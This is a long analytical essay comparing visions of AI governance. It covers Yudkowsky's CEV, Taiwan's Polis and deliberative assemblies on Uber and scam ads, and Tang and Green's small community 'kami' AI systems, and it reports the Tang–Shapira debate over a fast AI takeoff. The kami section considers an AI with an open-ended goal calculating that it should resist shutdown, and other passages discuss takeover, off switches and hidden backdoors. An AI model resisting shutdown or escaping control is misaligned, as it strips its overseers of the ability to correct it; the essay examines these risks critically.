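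But a shortage of time is no reason to prefer CEV. Before any takeoff, developers would have to specify it precisely and make sure that the AI kept to it while rewriting itself. Nobody knows how to do this with present methods. Shapira's argument better supports slowing down, and he told Tang that his favourite policy was to prepare a way for the leading countries to shut down AI development.

### Disagreement that never ends

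Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the hope of agreement in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write for themselves. They argue that much thinking about AI safety, including CEV, depends on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people would come to agree if they had enough time, information and freedom from bias. They suspect that AI safety can do without this axiom, just as mathematicians found that they could replace Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and still have a consistent geometry.

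Leibo and colleagues cite research in which disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. Some people think it is fair to share things equally, for example, while others would share by need, effort or rank. Societies hold together anyway because they have courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise, and a person can accept a judge's ruling without sharing the judge's values. Leibo and colleagues would therefore ask how people can live together, instead of how to align AI with "human values". They propose four principles: AI should fit the setting it works in, communities should be able to customise it, it should keep adapting, and many overlapping bodies should govern it, as in Elinor Ostrom's polycentric arrangements.

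The research cannot show what people would believe after centuries of reflection, but it does show that relying on convergence would be risky when handing the world to one AI. Managing disagreement also has a weakness, because stability can come from coercion or from powerful people defending a system that benefits them, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. A fair settlement usually needs parties strong enough to hold one another to it. Under a dominant AI, courts and legislatures would last only as long as the AI allowed.

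The best defense of CEV is that it doesn't need the axiom. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that there was one grand moral theory for everyone to discover, and CEV would act only where people's wishes agreed. A Christian and a Buddhist may never agree about the soul, but both would want the AI to stop a plague. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want such "emergency first aid" but would not want the AI to decide their futures. CEV also would not need a perfect model of anyone. It might predict with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would support a measure, without predicting how any particular person would vote. And if people, on reflection, wanted a patchwork of communities with courts to settle their disputes, CEV would recommend that.

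This answers the charge about convergence, but Leibo and colleagues also object that CEV ranks an idealised wish above the wishes people actually express. If 70% of a region votes against a measure and the AI predicts that their wiser selves would support it, the AI may go ahead. Yudkowsky would not let a politician do this. He wrote that between humans, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He thought a superintelligence needed different rules because simply obeying Fred could be fatal.

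### What communities would still decide

CEV starts from individuals. It would model how they influence one another and count how much they care about their town, church or nation, but it would not give those bodies votes of their own. A people of 5,000 makes up less than a millionth of humanity. Even if all its members passionately wanted to keep their way of life, they could rely on the AI's protection only if enough outsiders, on reflection, wanted the same or at least did not object. Many outsiders might support or accept that.

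A village that had just lost its pasture would also have nowhere to appeal. Yudkowsky thought that the AI should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they might start asking it for answers instead of working out their own philosophies. He wanted to protect human independence, but the result would be that nobody could tell the villagers why they had lost their pasture.

In other respects communities might decide a great deal. Yudkowsky hoped that the AI would set a few background rules, simple enough for anyone to learn, and leave the details of life alone. He saw CEV as a way to give humanity time to mature, followed by a gradual change to direct voting as people's decisions came closer to their volitions. The AI, however, would judge when people were ready. If CEV worked as designed, it would have no motive to delay the change, but people would have no independent way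 to check that it was working as designed.

A singleton guided by CEV would therefore probably leave communities in charge of much of daily life, and might eventually return the larger decisions to them, but communities would have no guaranteed part in those decisions. Their members' wishes would shape the first and most important decision without anyone consulting them.

One remedy would combine the two proposals. The AI could extrapolate and write a draft, which communities would debate and vote on before the AI did anything irreversible. The communities would, in effect, replace the Last Judge. Yudkowsky's doubt about letting the past veto the future applies here too, since voters in 1800 might well have rejected the abolition of slavery. The arrangement would also need an AI that waited for the vote and complied if the communities rejected the draft.

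## Taiwan's consultations on Uber and on scam advertisements

Taiwan has handled two disputes roughly as Goertzel and Pitt proposed, using software to help people work out a shared view. The first peaked in 2015, when Uber drivers were taking customers from licensed taxis. The second was over the many advertisements in 2024 that used deepfakes, AI-made imitations of well-known people, to sell fraudulent investments. Tang presents both as evidence that technology can strengthen a community's own judgement. They are fairly good evidence that it can help people find agreement, but much weaker evidence that the agreement caused what happened next.

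### How Polis finds agreement

The Uber consultation took place through vTaiwan, a process that volunteers from g0v, a community of Taiwanese programmers and activists, had set up at a minister's request. Its best-known tool was Polis, an open-source program for large discussions. Participants can post short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They cannot reply to a statement, so anyone who wants to counter one has to post a statement of their own.

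Polis processes the votes in four steps:

1. It makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0.
2. With 100 statements, each person's row is a point in a space of 100 dimensions. Polis finds the two directions in which people differ most and uses them to draw a flat map, on which people who vote alike appear close together. Statisticians call this principal component analysis.
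3. A clustering algorithm divides the people on the map into groups.
4. Polis gives each statement a score for "group-informed consensus", which is high only if every group tends to agree with it.

Polis calculates (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2) for each group and multiplies the results to get the score. The added 1 and 2 stop a few early votes from counting too much. A group's result is one half before anyone in it has voted on the statement, and a single agreement raises it to two thirds instead of 1.

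Suppose 80 people who like Uber form one group and 20 taxi drivers form another, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree, group of 80 | Agree, group of 20 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber should carry on as it is | 78 | 4 | 82 | 79/82 × 5/22 = 0.22 |
| Every driver should insure passengers | 56 | 14 | 70 | 57/82 × 15/22 = 0.47 |

The first statement has more total support, but the second scores much higher because most people in both groups accept it. Bridging means ranking statements by their support across opposed groups instead of by their total support.

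Community Notes, the system X uses to add corrections to posts, applies the same idea with different mathematics. It treats each rating of a note as the sum of an overall average, the rater's generosity, the note's helpfulness, and the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's. Praise from people who share the note's viewpoint mostly raises the last term, so a note needs praise from people who usually disagree to score well on helpfulness. Tang (2025), in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down*, recommends this as a model for deciding how AI should behave. But a true note stays hidden if one side refuses to accept it.

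Bridging protects small groups, but it can also give them a veto. Suppose someone adds 30 fake accounts to the example, and Polis treats them as a third group. If they all support the first statement and reject the second, the scores become 0.21 and 0.015, so the more divisive statement wins. In a speech in March 2026, Tang described research with Bostrom and 20 others on networks of AI agents that maintain false identities and simulate a public that does not exist. Polis needs a way to keep such agents out.

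A statement can also score high without helping anyone write a law. For example, "Passengers should be safe" might get 76 agreements from the first group and 19 from the second, for a score of 0.85.

### What happened after the vote on Uber

Early votes on Uber split participants into supporters and opponents. Over several weeks, people posted statements that appealed to both sides. Nearly everyone agreed, for example, that the government should use the occasion to make taxi companies improve their service. Officials, Uber and taxi associations then discussed the results at a meeting that anyone could watch online.

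Resolving the Uber issue took considerably longer than the "few short months" Tang described in the July 2026 interview on SayIt, where Tang also said that "we put the resulting ideas into law". The consultation was in the summer of 2015, and the government introduced a new category of app-based taxis, which did not have to be yellow, in the autumn of 2016. Uber kept using drivers without taxi licences. Legislators then raised the maximum fine to NT$25 million, and Uber suspended its service in February 2017. It returned two months later with licensed rental-car companies. In 2019 the transport ministry tightened the rules on those companies, and Uber moved towards working with licensed taxis.

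Polis may well have helped officials see which rules most people would accept. But the agreement did not bind Uber, which changed its business only under the threat of large fines.

Ministries promised to respond to what vTaiwan's participants had agreed, but no law obliged them to adopt it. Chris Horton reported in MIT Technology Review in 2018 that vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues and that about 80% had led to government action. This is a high rate for a process without legal force, but an issue usually needed a willing ministry before it reached vTaiwan, so the cases were probably easier than average.

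After that, people used vTaiwan much less. Jaclyn Tsai, the minister who had sponsored it, left office in 2016. Tang joined the cabinet that year and developed official alternatives, including more than a hundred "collaboration meetings" between officials and the public. Volunteers had little reason to give up their evenings for a process that ministries could ignore, and the pandemic interrupted their regular meetings. Some of them revived vTaiwan in 2023 for discussions about AI. Its history suggests that a community's influence is fragile when it depends on a sympathetic minister and unpaid organisers.

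### What the 2024 assembly discussed

Participants in vTaiwan volunteered, so it is hard to know whom they represented. In 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs, which Tang then led, invited people at random instead.

In Tang's account, the ministry sent 200,000 text messages asking what people should do together about the scam advertisements. Thousands volunteered, and the organisers used stratified random sampling, which matches the sample to the population on chosen characteristics, to pick 447 of them. They met online in tables of ten. Each person could propose anything, but had to persuade the other nine that they could at least live with it. Tang gives three examples of what they proposed:

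- Platforms should label every advertisement "probably a scam" until the advertiser has signed it digitally.
- If someone loses NT$7 million to an unsigned advertisement, the platform should share liability for the full amount.
- If a foreign platform ignores this liability, Taiwan should slow its connections by 1% for each day that it does so.

Tang says that each idea won more than 85% approval and became law within a couple of months.

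The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* confirms the 200,000 messages, the 447 participants and the small groups, but describes a different subject and procedure. The assembly, held on 23 March 2024, discussed how large platforms should use AI to make information more trustworthy. The text message, which the Taiwanese fact-checking site Cofacts preserved, invited people to register for an assembly on that subject and did not mention scam advertisements.

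The organisers used deliberative polling, a method from Stanford University. They wrote policy options in advance, with advice from seven experts. Participants answered a survey, read about the options, discussed them in 44 groups, questioned a panel of specialists and answered the survey again. The ministry does not mention Tang's rule about persuading the other nine people.

Some groups may still have proposed the three measures, since the ministry says that participants worried about how to enforce penalties against foreign companies. But it gives no support figures for any of the three. The closest proposals in its survey were broader:

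| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| Government should bear primary responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Government should impose large fines on platforms whose misuse of AI harms it | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until they are corrected | 90.4% | 83.5% |
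| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Support for regulation was therefore very high before participants discussed it and fell slightly afterwards, so the assembly did not unite a divided public. The first two rows also suggest that participants agreed rather easily with whatever the survey proposed, since at least 71.5% of them must have said both that platforms should bear primary responsibility and that the government should.

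The last row is better evidence that people were thinking. Support for disclosing algorithms fell by more than 25 percentage points, perhaps because participants realised that scammers could study a published algorithm to get around it. Participants' scores on a short knowledge test also rose by about half a question, and the share who thought their opinion mattered in their community rose by 17.3 percentage points to 60.8%. The organisers had no comparison group and measured all this on the same afternoon, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

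The sample was less representative than Tang has claimed. Only 1,760 of the 200,000 messages produced a valid response. Tang wrote in 2025 that the participants mirrored the whole population by age, education, region and occupation, but the ministry matched them by age, gender and residence. About 88% had at least a college degree, compared with roughly half of Taiwanese adults, and about 93% used a computer or the internet at work, compared with 54% of Taiwan's workforce. The sample included almost no people who rarely use computers, some of whom may be especially easy to deceive online.

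### How far the advertisements fell

Tang has described the results in several ways. According to the 2025 article, the scam advertisements "were gone" by that year. Tang told Shapira on Doom Debates that there were "just no deepfake ads anymore" on Facebook or YouTube in Taiwan. In the SayIt interview, Tang said they had fallen by more than 94%. On another occasion, Tang used the same figure for deepfake impersonation scams themselves, not the advertisements for them.

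The 94% figure comes from the ministry, which gave it as the fall in advertisements impersonating people in a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2025) republished. The ministry also said that investment scam advertisements had fallen by 96%. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026) reports that its scans detected a peak of 38,139 impersonation advertisements a week in 2024 and about 670 a week in June 2026, a fall of 98%. High-risk financial advertisements fell from 77,484 a week to about 388. Unless the two categories overlap, the scans were still detecting around 150 advertisements a day.

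These figures probably overstate the improvement somewhat. They compare the worst week of 2024 with an average month in 2026, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. The ministry can also count only the scams it detects, and scammers have reason to disguise their advertisements. Reuters found that in Japan, Meta worked out which search terms regulators used in its public advertisement library, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams that appeared. This made the library look cleaner than it otherwise would have. Meta replied that it had removed those advertisements from its platforms too. Meta later used the tactic in several other countries, though Reuters did not name Taiwan among them.

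Other evidence suggests that the improvement was real. The Taipei Times (2025) described a reporter who tried to place scam advertisements on Meta's platforms and found that Taiwan and Singapore were off limits. Mashdigi reported police data showing that the number of fake-investment cases and the money lost had both fallen by more than 70% since August 2024. This fall is smaller than the fall in advertisements, perhaps because fraudsters can also reach people by telephone or private message, but it is a better measure of the harm to victims.

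Meta's tests found that advertiser verification immediately reduced scam advertisements in Taiwan and Singapore by at most 29%. This is consistent with the ministry's account, because Meta tested one measure over a short period and may have counted a wider range of scams. But it suggests that verification explains only part of the decline. If verification had cut 100 scam advertisements to 71, and only 6 were left in the end, something else would have removed about 92% of those 71. The ministry had also built an AI system to scan Meta's advertisements and opened a website where the public could report fraud. By July 2026 the site had received more than 1.1 million reports, and the authorities had confirmed about half of them.

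### What the law did and what the assembly did

Taiwan's Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act resembles Tang's three proposals but is less drastic. *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners, describes its main requirements. Platforms must verify who places and who pays for each advertisement, but a digital signature is only one of several permitted methods. They must remove a suspected scam within 24 hours of learning about it, and may share liability for victims' losses if they don't. A foreign platform without an office in Taiwan must appoint a representative there. In serious cases, the government can restrict a platform's traffic or block the platform.

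The government was already moving in this direction. In 2023, after a sharp rise in investment scams, Taiwan passed legislation requiring platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. On 7 March 2024, about two weeks before the assembly, Tang told legislators that the government would regulate large advertising platforms by law, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Tang expected at the time to do this by amending a cybersecurity law. Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024) reported that the cabinet approved the anti-fraud package on 9 May. The legislature passed the new act in July, and the duty to verify advertisers began on 1 January 2025.

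The ministry says it used participants' views, together with those of AI companies, to support the draft act. This is a more modest claim than Tang's. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024), a case record, lists changes in participants' knowledge and opinions as results of the assembly, but no law.

A simpler explanation of why Meta complied is money. Its staff wrote that Taiwanese regulators had threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. They estimated that advertisements breaking the company's own rules brought in about $342 million a year in Taiwan, so fines on only 1,900 advertisements would have cancelled that income. They concluded that leaving Taiwan would be cheaper than disobeying. The ministry fined Meta only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations, which suggests that the threat of fines influenced Meta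 more than the actual fines did.

Taiwan had built a filter and threatened fines large enough to make Meta consider leaving, but in the March 2026 speech Tang said that impersonation advertisements fell "because we gave people a voice" and not because of a smarter filter. The assembly's most plausible contribution was political. Tang argues that its results showed legislators that lobbying could not justify a vote against the law. In Hong Kong, one of Meta's lobbyists wrote, "skillful negotiations" had persuaded regulators to drop a rule that would have forced the company to verify financial advertisers. But Singapore also made Meta verify advertisers, apparently without such an assembly, so Taiwan might have done the same, though perhaps more slowly or with a weaker law.

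### AI as a mediator

Polis only ranks statements that people have written. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether an AI could write the shared statement itself. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, called their system the "Habermas Machine", after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with small groups in the following way:

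1. Each person writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's view.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system chooses one by a simulated vote.
4. People criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, a useful but fairly small improvement. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so trained mediators might have done better than the AI. Participants exchanged written comments through the system without talking to one another, and no government had promised to act on the results.

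The experiment by Tessler and colleagues is stronger evidence than either Taiwanese case on whether software can help people agree, because the researchers could compare different ways of mediating the same discussion. The Taiwanese cases are better evidence on whether such methods can work in real politics.

California has since tried to do the same. Tang advises Engaged California, the state government's platform for public consultation. The state first used it to consult people affected by the Eaton and Palisades fires in Los Angeles about preventing and limiting wildfires. It then consulted state employees about how to introduce AI while leaving people in charge of decisions, and Californians whose jobs AI affects about their future. In the third consultation, Tang says, people of different political views agreed that AI should serve communities. But this is almost as hard to oppose as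 "passengers should be safe", and Tang mentions no resulting law or policy change. A better test would be whether participants also agreed on something costly, such as who should pay to retrain people who lose their jobs.

A newer platform, Habermolt, goes further than the Habermas Machine. Each user teaches an AI agent their opinions and the points on which they will not compromise, and the agents then deliberate with one another. Hundreds of agents took part in two sessions that Tang described in March 2026, and 85% converged on democratic processes, rather than fixed values, as the way to align AI. People who choose to join such a platform are not a representative sample of the public. Habermolt is also open to Tang's own objection to digital doubles, since the agents deliberate for their users.

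### Shapira's twenty percent

Shapira admired Taiwan's experiments, but on Doom Debates he doubted that they could make government more than about twenty percent better, a guess he made "knowing very little". He suspected that governments would bring their usual problems into the new process. He also wondered whether the assembly had been overkill, because its ideas seemed fairly obvious. Tang replied that sounding obvious was the aim, since an idea that both sides accept often sounds that way once someone has said it. Tang agreed that governments' usual problems would remain, and therefore wanted schools, families and towns to learn these methods too.

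The guess is hard to test without knowing what Shapira meant by twenty percent. If it measures how much more people agree, it is higher than the increase the Habermas Machine achieved. It looks too low as a measure of the success of Taiwan's whole campaign against scam advertisements, but most of that success came from ordinary regulation and only part from the assembly.

Even a modest contribution from the assembly could matter a good deal. If its only effect was to bring the law forward by six months, and impersonation advertisements would otherwise have stayed at their peak, Taiwan avoided roughly 970,000 of them. This is an upper limit, because the peak was unlikely to last, but avoiding even a fraction of that number would justify one afternoon of 447 people's time.

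Shapira's worry about speed is harder to answer. Taiwan passed a new law four months after the assembly, and platforms had to verify advertisers five months after that. That is quick for a legislature, but a law made at that pace would come too late in a takeoff lasting weeks.

### How far Taiwan's power reached

In both cases, people could rely on a state stronger than the company. Taiwan could fine Uber until it suspended its service, and threaten Meta with losses greater than its profits in the country. Polis and the assembly helped people decide what they wanted but gave them no way to enforce it. Even unanimous agreement would have had little effect against an AI that could defy the Taiwanese state.

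Taiwan also had no power outside its borders. Many scammers advertise in several countries. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its algorithms showed the same advertisements more often to people elsewhere. According to an internal document from March 2025, the revenue was "rerouted to the remaining target countries" and the harm would move with it. The people who saw more scams had taken no part in Taiwan's assembly and could not vote for its legislators. Meta's staff wrote that unless governments enforced verification globally, the company would mostly be moving scams from one country to another.

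## The kami: small AI systems that answer to one community

Taiwan's consultations lasted a few weeks or a single afternoon, and participants then depended on the state to act on what they said. Tang and Caroline Green, director of research at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, want communities to have something more lasting. They propose small AI systems called kami, after the spirits that guard particular rivers, forests and villages in Japan's Shinto tradition. A school, union, congregation or neighbourhood would run its own. Members could inspect the system, contest what it does and shut it down, according to the project's website, Civic AI.

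### The ethics of care

The design draws on the ethics of care, a school of moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another instead of from rules or outcomes. Tang and Green use the version developed by the American political theorist Joan Tronto, who defines care as everything people do to maintain and repair their world so that they can live in it well. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), she divided care into four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and seeing how the recipient responds. She later added a fifth, "caring with", in which citizens share the work of care and trust one another to continue it.

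Tang chose care ethics because of AI's speed. In a manifesto on Civic AI, Tang supposes that AI becomes a thousand or even ten thousand times faster than people. At a thousand times human speed, an AI could do about six weeks' work while a village held a one-hour meeting. People who judged the AI by its outcomes might notice harm too late to stop it. People who gave it rules would have to trust it to follow the intent of the rules as well as the wording. Care ethics assumes that power is unequal. A good nurse, for example, is stronger than a frail patient and knows more, but works at the patient's pace.

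This explains why a fast AI should wait for people, but not what would make it wait. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* says the approach complements existing technical methods, which "remain indispensable". A kami therefore still needs an underlying model that does what its makers intend.

### Six principles and how to test them

Tang and Green call their principles the 6-Pack of Care. The first five follow Tronto's phases. Tang and Green added the sixth, symbiosis, because her theory does not address what would stop many caring systems from competing until one dominated the rest.

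Suppose a care home installs an AI assistant that writes up each shift and answers residents' questions. The principles might apply to it like this:

| Principle | What it demands | A test in the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Find out what the people closest to the problem need before optimising anything | Did anyone leave out the night staff, or the residents with dementia? |
| Responsibility | Name who answers for the system, with what authority, and what happens if they fail | Can a resident's daughter find out who must correct a wrong record, and by when? |
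| Competence | Show that the system works in practice and fails safely | If it runs beside the staff for a month without affecting care, how many harmful mistakes do they find? |
| Responsiveness | Let the people affected contest results and force repairs | Does a mistake that a resident reported come back in the next version? |
| Solidarity | Reward cooperation and make it easy to leave | Can the home take its records, and the promises it received, to another supplier? |
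| Symbiosis | Keep the system local, limited and temporary | If the home switches it off on Friday, do residents still get proper care on Saturday? |

A system can easily fail the first test while looking successful. *Attentiveness in Long-Term Care AI* (Green, 2026) describes a care worker who ends a twelve-hour night shift with an hour of paperwork that a new transcription tool was supposed to handle. A dashboard shows that the tool saves time, but nobody asked her or the people she looks after what they needed.

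An AI system's competence also depends on where it is used. In Accelerating AI Ethics' podcast episode *6-Pack of Care* (2025), Green recalls a person whose AI system at home had been good at reminders. When the person fell, a helper asked the system how to lift them. It advised calling an ambulance, but none was available. That advice would have been sensible in a town with enough ambulances, so a laboratory test might never have revealed the problem.

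For responsiveness, Tang recommends Weval, a website where communities write their own tests for AI models. Developers can run these tests on every new version, as they already do with mathematics problems. People who have suffered a harm can use the tests to define it, but the tests do not force a company to fix anything.

The project's measures have thresholds instead of scores to maximise, which is a form of satisficing. According to Civic AI, each community decides what is "good enough", because chasing a higher score would invite people to game it. The threshold is very important because, if satisfying 70% of residents is enough, the supplier has little reason to help the other 30%, who may be the same people on every measure. Tang's own assembly on scam advertisements might have failed a strict test of attentiveness, since it had few participants without a college degree.

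### Local, bounded and easy to switch off

Tang does not assume a kami would stay small by nature. The manifesto lists limits people would have to build in, including caps on resources, an end date, agreements not to expand, and a fresh democratic decision before the system takes on anything new. Some existing software already has a narrow scope. Dedicate, a chatbot Green's institute created for people who look after relatives, answered that it didn't know when Tang asked it what equipment to bring to a podcast.

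A local system is easier to repair. In the July interview on SayIt, Tang used GPT-4o as an example. Some users had healthy relationships with it, while others became dependent. OpenAI could not reliably tell them apart, so it withdrew the model from everyone, which was unfair to the people the model had helped. If each community had its own copy, a community could change or delete its copy without affecting the others.

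Tang says people could switch off a kami "with no regret" once its community had healed, moved on or ceased to exist. This is meant to avoid the problem Bostrom described, in which almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep existing. But the goal Tang proposes, a community's "relational health", is open-ended. A capable agent with that goal might calculate that the community would be worse off without it, and resist shutdown. Safe shutdown therefore depends on limits outside the goal, such as a timer the system cannot change, and on the system being too weak to get around them. Both conditions are fairly easy to meet today for a system that runs on a laptop.

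Civic AI's *Inside the Kami* argues on technical grounds for small systems. It cites recent work by the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun in favour of bounded, specialised designs, which are easier to oversee than one general-purpose AI. It also concedes that no design can settle who has a right to be heard or what is just.

Kami would also need a way to deal with one another. Tang proposes federation, meaning shared rules for all of them, and subsidiarity, meaning that the most local level able to solve a problem should solve it. In ROOST, a project that develops open-source safety tools, platforms such as Discord and Roblox can train their own systems to detect images of child abuse and share what those systems learn, without handing control to a single company. This works because all the platforms want to detect these images. But if a kami advised an upstream village to take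 more water from a river, the village downstream would need someone to decide whether this was still a local matter. The European Union, which also applies subsidiarity, has a court that can rule on such questions.

A community can also mistreat its own members. A majority could tune a village's kami to its own values and use it to watch everyone else. Tang answers that people belong to many overlapping communities, so no single kami could dominate a whole person. This protects someone in a large city much better than someone in a closed sect. Tronto counted parochialism, caring only about people nearby, among the dangers of care, whereas Tang's manifesto proposes a "parochial" scope for kami. A narrow scope makes a machine safer, but the people who run it still have to care about neighbouring communities.

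### A kami for one father

Tang's own example has a single user. After Tang's father decided that his conversations with GPT-4o were doing him no good, the family built him a replacement. It uses Gemma 4, a model whose weights Google publishes, and runs on an ordinary Mac. It can read most of the handwritten notes he photographs, and it connects to the outside world only through the messaging app Signal. Tang's mother wrote its one purpose, which is for him to leave each exchange with peace of mind, less attached to the screen and more engaged with the world around him.

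Tang said it "worked beautifully", but also called it "n of 1", a trial with one participant. Tang gave no figures for his sleep or screen time. He had recognised his problem before he got the kami, which may have been the hardest step. He may also have been recovering from his health scare, and the relatives who built the kami were giving him their attention. Any of these could have helped him, so the case cannot show how much of the improvement came from the kami.

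His family was unusual too, since Tang is a well-known programmer. Tang says that anyone with a computer that has 16 gigabytes of memory can tune a small model at home. That may be enough memory, but most families would still need help doing it.

The purpose could go wrong. A flattering chatbot also gives people peace of mind, and a man who describes chest pains may need a warning, not reassurance. The instruction to reduce his dependence on the screen should counteract the flattery, but someone has to check that it does. His wife also wrote the purpose for him, and in a less happy family the same arrangement could let one person control another's confidant. He should be able to contest the purpose under the project's fourth principle.

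The example shows that a family can run a useful AI system that no company can alter or withdraw, but the family could not have made it alone. Tang acknowledges that the initial training of such models still happens in the cloud, and that publishing a model's weights does not prove it has no hidden backdoors. For now, kami depend on a few large developers continuing to give their models away.

### Apples, farmers and an aeroplane

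Shapira challenged Tang's approach on Doom Debates in January 2026, but they agreed on a surprising amount. Tang accepted that a city block of computers could one day outperform everyone now alive combined. Shapira imagined leaving a model called Claude 8 alone for a week and returning to find Claude 90. Tang found this kind of takeoff plausible, and accepted the label "foomer" but not "doomer".

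Tang and Shapira first disagreed about whether anyone could estimate the probability of catastrophe. Tang's answer was "not a number", because Tang treated risk as capability divided by visibility and said that people cannot see into present models well enough to do the division. Shapira thought that 10% to 90% was a reasonable range and that an estimate of one in a million was clearly wrong.

Tang's formula supports Shapira's view more than Tang's, because the risk keeps rising if visibility falls towards zero while capability grows. Tang also described the uncertainty as a flat line from 0 to 100%. A flat distribution has an average of 50% and leaves only a 1% chance that the risk is below 1%. Tang called the average "cosmetic", but people deciding how much to spend on prevention need a figure like it.

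Their main dispute was whether slow people could keep a place beside a fast AI. Tang borrowed the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that people and crops domesticated each other. Farmers move thousands of times faster than rice grows and could bulldoze the field, but they look after it. Shapira replied that farmers had changed their crops a great deal and kept them only because they still needed them. He suggested that by 2100 people might print apples cell by cell and have no use for the tree's DNA. He described apples as "in the process of being shaken off" by humanity.

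Tang answered that the apple could be inside the plane. People would be part of whatever took off, a relationship Tang called symbiogenesis, which is the biological term for separate organisms merging into one. The ancestors of mitochondria were free-living bacteria that came to live inside other cells more than a billion years ago. Mitochondria now supply energy to nearly every cell in the human body, but they have lost almost all their original genes and can no longer live independently. People might likewise survive a takeoff as useful parts of a larger system that they couldn't steer.

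Tang argued that people were already inside because AI companies "literally contain humans". Shapira pointed out that the AI systems they build do not. At present, people in those companies still direct the work, but their place is secure only if the companies cannot do better without them, or if someone makes sure that they stay.

### Small fires, portable accounts and glass horses

Shapira's main worry was again that people would have too little time for trial and error. He expected them to have perhaps seven years, based on forecasts at the time, and noted how little the United States had done to prepare for another pandemic in the five years after COVID-19 arrived.

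Tang replied that failures would first happen on a small scale, and that people could learn from these "small fires". Taiwan began to prepare for the next epidemic immediately after SARS, and it reported only seven deaths from COVID-19 in 2020. Learning this way requires an early failure that resembles the later one and enough time between the two. In a poem Tang read in the July interview, the amount of work an AI can finish alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow almost fivefold in nine months, roughly the time between Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements and the start of its advertiser checks. A rule designed for one generation of AI would then first apply to a very different one. An AI that behaved well only while it was weak might also cause no small fires.

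Shapira also predicted that some company would sell AI that maximises whatever its customer chooses. Tang agreed that social media companies already use such systems, and argued that law could change their incentives. Telephone customers became freer to leave bad providers once they could keep their numbers. A Utah law that was due to take effect in July 2026 similarly lets people who move to another social network take their contacts with them, and requires the old network to forward new posts and reactions. Tang wants similar rules for AI services.

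Portability would help people whose AI exploits them, because they could leave without losing everything, but it would do nothing about customers who are happy with a maximiser. For example, an investment firm whose AI raises its returns at everyone else's expense would not want to switch. Stopping that firm would require a rule about what its AI may do to other people.

Tang's third reply was to change how AI is designed. Tang compared present models to a wooden Trojan horse, whose contents nobody can see, and wanted developers to build a glass one. One candidate was Power Retention, a design by the company Manifest AI that keeps a fixed-size memory as it reads instead of comparing each word with all the earlier ones. Tang gave roughly even odds that within two years developers could build leading models without the transformer's attention mechanism.

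This reply comes closest to meeting Shapira's objection, because people who could reliably read an AI's intentions could stop it before a takeoff. But a smaller memory is not necessarily readable, since older networks of this kind also store what they have learned in large sets of numbers whose meaning is obscure. And readable AIs would protect people only if nobody deployed an unreadable one. Tang conceded that if humanity failed to switch to a more interpretable design, "we're certainly doomed".

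Shapira wanted an off switch built into AI chips so that the shutdown he favoured would be possible. Tang compared this to demanding a halt to all refrigeration when scientists first suspected that it was damaging the ozone layer. Tang thought that governments should first improve their measurements and pay for alternatives, then phase out the old technology, as they did with ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Shapira objected that the world had decades to deal with the ozone problem. Tang said that a shorter timeline did not change the trade-off, but it surely does, because an alternative that takes five years comes too late if the danger arrives in three. Preparing a switch would also be much less disruptive than using it, although whoever controlled it would have great power.

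### A bounded system against an unbounded one

The largest gap in the proposal is that an agreement not to expand restrains only those who keep it. Every limit on a kami makes it safer for the community that runs it, but also weaker against anyone who accepts no limits.

If eight million kami each ran on one laptop, and a chip in a data centre did fifty times as much work as a laptop, the kami together would equal 160,000 such chips. That would fill a very large data centre, but the biggest AI companies have more chips than that, with far faster connections between them. A company can also buy more chips next year, whereas each kami would need its community's permission to grow.

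Having many kami gives some protection, because an attacker who defeats one has not defeated the others. The manifesto praises this kind of diversity. But if most communities build on the same few free models, a single flaw could expose nearly all of them.

The kind of attack matters as well. If someone tries to misuse each of the eight million kami once, and each has a 99.9% chance of resisting, about 8,000 will fail. This would be an excellent result against fraud, since each failure would harm only a few people. But if the attacker wanted help making a dangerous virus, one failure could be enough, provided the kami were capable of giving that help.

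### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a general answer, which he called d/acc, in his essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for several things, including defence, decentralisation and democracy. He argued that people should speed up technologies such as vaccines, clean indoor air and software that is hard to hack, which protect them without giving anyone power over others. Buterin pointed to Switzerland, whose mountains helped make it difficult to conquer and whose cantons still hold a great deal of power. If defence takes few enough resources, a community can survive beside a much stronger neighbour.

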